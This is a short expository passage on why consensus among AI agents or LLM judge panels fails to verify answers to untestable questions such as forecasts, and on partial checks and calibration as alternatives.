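Many questions, such as forecasts and disputed diagnoses, can't be settled by a test before the agents need to stop. The agents then have to rely on ratings from models that may share the same mistake. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models with 25 times the compute of a single answer did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports the same problem in question answering and forecasting, where models often agree with one another and often make the same mistakes. The problem also affects the evaluation of AI systems, because companies increasingly use LLMs as judges, often in panels (Ding, 2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*).

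A system may still be able to test parts of such a question. It can check whether a cited document contains the sentence an agent attributes to it, whether a calculation is correct, or whether two dates conflict. These checks can rule out an answer that depends on a false detail, but they can't show which of two answers is better when both fit the known facts.

A designer can also measure how often the procedure was right on similar questions with known answers, and report that accuracy with each new answer. It is a better guide than the agents' confidence, but only while the new questions resemble the old ones. When two answers pass every available check, the system should report both, along with the fact that would decide between them, instead of holding another vote.
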